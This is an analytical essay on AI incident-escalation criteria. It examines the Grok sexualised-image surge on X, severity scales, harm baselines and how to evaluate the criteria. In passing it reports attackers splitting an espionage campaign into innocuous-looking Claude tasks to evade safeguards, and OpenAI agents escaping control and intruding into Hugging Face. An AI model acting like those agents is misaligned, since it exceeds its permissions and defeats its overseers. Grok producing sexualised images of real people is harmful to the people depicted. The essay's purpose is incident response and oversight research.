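Nobody established how many images were non-consensual. CCDH cautioned that it did not examine the original photos, the requests or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. According to Copyleaks, the trend had begun with adult performers who asked Grok for pictures of themselves. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of people who called on Grok in a reply were replying to someone else's post. That figure includes ordinary questions as well as image requests, but it suggests that consent was uncommon.

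### What X did

X left the feature open to everyone for more than a week after Musk's post. On January 3, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X limited image generation to paying users on January 8 or 9 (accounts differ). On January 14 it announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that by then the share of Grok's images on X that showed people wearing very little had fallen from about half to below 10%.

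The fall on X did not mean that the incident was contained. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could keep making sexual images in private and outside researchers could not sample them. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on January 15. Deleting a post does not remove the copies people have saved. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that the problem continued later in the year.

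Outsiders could count the images only because Grok posted them in public. Even there, access was uncertain. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch on sexualised images. xAI itself could have counted every image on all its services as Grok made it.

### When level 3 never becomes level 4

Gomez and colleagues rate a single Grok image at level 2 or 3, which is too low to escalate, and none of the conditions for immediate escalation applied. The incident escalated only because criterion 4 allowed them to treat the images as one incident with a shared cause. An assessor could have grouped the images this way by December 31, when Copyleaks had already noticed hundreds of similar ones.

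Their account of the next step is contradictory. They write that the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots both passed the severity criterion once they assessed the cases together, and that the deepfakes reached level 4 to 5 in aggregate. But they also report that when they applied the scale's written definitions, both incidents scored level 3 in several categories and neither reached level 4 in any. The scale has no way to combine scores across categories, so the two escalations seem to rest on their judgement that the scale was wrong. They support this judgement by noting that regulators treated both harms as severe, but regulators are meant to use the test to decide when to act, so it cannot depend on their having already acted.

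An incident involving millions of images can stay at level 3 on MIT's privacy scale, because level 4 requires more than a million affected people and one person may appear in many images. Conger and colleagues mention a deepfake website that hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 each. At that ratio, 1.8 million images would show about 160,000 people. Nobody has counted the actual number, but it may be higher, since only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures.

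The scale would work better if it defined the harms it handles badly, such as distress and loss of dignity, and set the number of victims at which each becomes level 4. Treating three level 3 ratings as one level 4 would be simpler, but an assessor might record one woman's humiliation under privacy, psychological harm and discrimination, and so count it three times.

### Four ways to miss an incident

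Gomez and colleagues identify four features of incident rules that cause responders to miss serious incidents. One is waiting for confirmed harm, as the EU and California mostly do. A developer may see a model help someone plan a biological attack, but the harm would happen outside the developer's systems, perhaps months later. If the rule requires proof of harm, the developer has no incident to report, even though it is the only organisation that knows of the danger. Gomez and colleagues propose Criterion 3 to fix this problem.

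Rules that judge each incident on its own miss harm that is small in each instance but large in total. Attackers can exploit the same weakness, as the operators of the espionage campaign did by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Security teams already address this by using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, to connect minor observations into evidence of one campaign. Criterion 4 applies the idea to AI incidents, though the assessor still has to know that the incidents share a cause.

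Other rules set thresholds that nobody can test under pressure. To decide whether an AI system has infringed EU laws protecting fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the relevant laws, work out what would infringe each one, and find signs of it in its own data. This would take substantial research, and the developer may have only two days. Numerical thresholds are easier to test but can be far too high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below California's limits.

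The last problem is applying rules meant for events to ongoing conditions, such as the psychological harm from chatbots. This harm is always present and crosses borders, so it always meets criterion 6. If meeting that criterion were enough to escalate, the alarm would never stop and people would ignore it. Otherwise, a serious harm could continue for years without anyone escalating it.

### Watching for abnormal change

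For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues propose watching for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. Banks monitor fraud this way. They expect some losses every month, compare current losses with a baseline, and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance.

The Grok incident would have been an easy case. Grok published about 35,000 images a day in the nine days before Musk's post and about 490,000 a day in the nine days starting with it, a 14-fold increase. Even a lax rule, such as escalating at ten times the normal volume, would have triggered while the images were still appearing, and xAI had the data to apply one.

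Responders need to watch both the share of harmful outputs and the total number. Sexualised images made up about half of Grok's output before the surge, according to Bouchaud's sample, and between 41% and 65% during it, depending on the definition. A monitor that tracked only this share might not have triggered, even though the number of images had grown enormously. With chatbots and self-harm, however, the share of bad replies was the better sign.

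A baseline can also make an intolerable situation look normal. If Bouchaud's 53% held throughout the nine days before Musk's post, Grok published about 165,000 images of people wearing very little in that time, and a monitor would have recorded this as the normal level. The Bank of England requires financial firms to set an absolute limit, the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. Grok could have exceeded such a limit before the surge.

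A baseline that moves with the data can hide slow growth. Suppose harm grows by 5% a week and responders compare each week with the average of the previous four. The ratio will always be about 1.13, so a rule that triggers at double the average will never trigger, even though harm is more than 12 times as great after a year. Responders would see the growth if they also compared each week with last year's baseline.

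Comparing companies is harder because they measure different things. OpenAI has counted users who show signs of severe distress. Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation will undermine a user's judgement. Anthropic found a severe form in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Gomez and colleagues want companies to agree on definitions before anyone sets tolerances. Their own paper shows why this is needed, because it includes suicidal thoughts in OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania.

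### How good is the evidence?

The study is more useful for finding faults in rules than for showing that its own test works. Working through real cases exposed the gap in the severity scale, which the criteria alone would not have revealed. But Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, wrote the criteria, applied them, and decided which results were correct. Someone who thinks the espionage campaign needed no international response, or that the ricin case did, would score the test differently.

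They also did not measure a false-alarm rate. They chose incidents to cover serious risks and included no sample of the minor failures and harmless alerts that responders mostly deal with. Even if an assessor tried the test on ten harmless incidents and escalated none, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, by the formula used earlier for an outbreak with no deaths. Ruling out a rate above 2% would take 149 harmless incidents without a false alarm.

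Hindsight probably helped as well. The method includes asking what evidence was available at different times, but the published table gives one outcome per incident and no date. For the Grok images, an assessor on January 1 would have had Copyleaks' estimate of one image a minute and many public examples. Oh's figure of 6,700 an hour was available by January 8, and estimates of the total did not appear until January 22. An assessor might have chosen a different outcome on each date, and the earliest matters most to responders.

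A better trial would give assessors a series of dated files for each incident, each containing only what responders knew at that point, say after six hours, one day and ten days. Developers would have to supply their internal records, since the public often knows nothing at those points. At least two people would rate each file separately and give a confidence level before seeing the next one. Another group, who had not seen the ratings, would decide from the full record which incidents had needed an international response. The organisers could then count missed incidents and false alarms at each stage and measure how long the test took to trigger.

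Assessors will remember how famous incidents ended, so the organisers would need obscure cases or ones that happened after the criteria were fixed. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face is recent enough, because Gomez and colleagues based their criteria on the rules as they stood in April 2026. The file for June 27 would contain the port sweep and the other signs that the on-call staff saw that day. An assessor would have to judge from it whether OpenAI had lost control of its agents. It had, but the file would not contain the proof until July 5.
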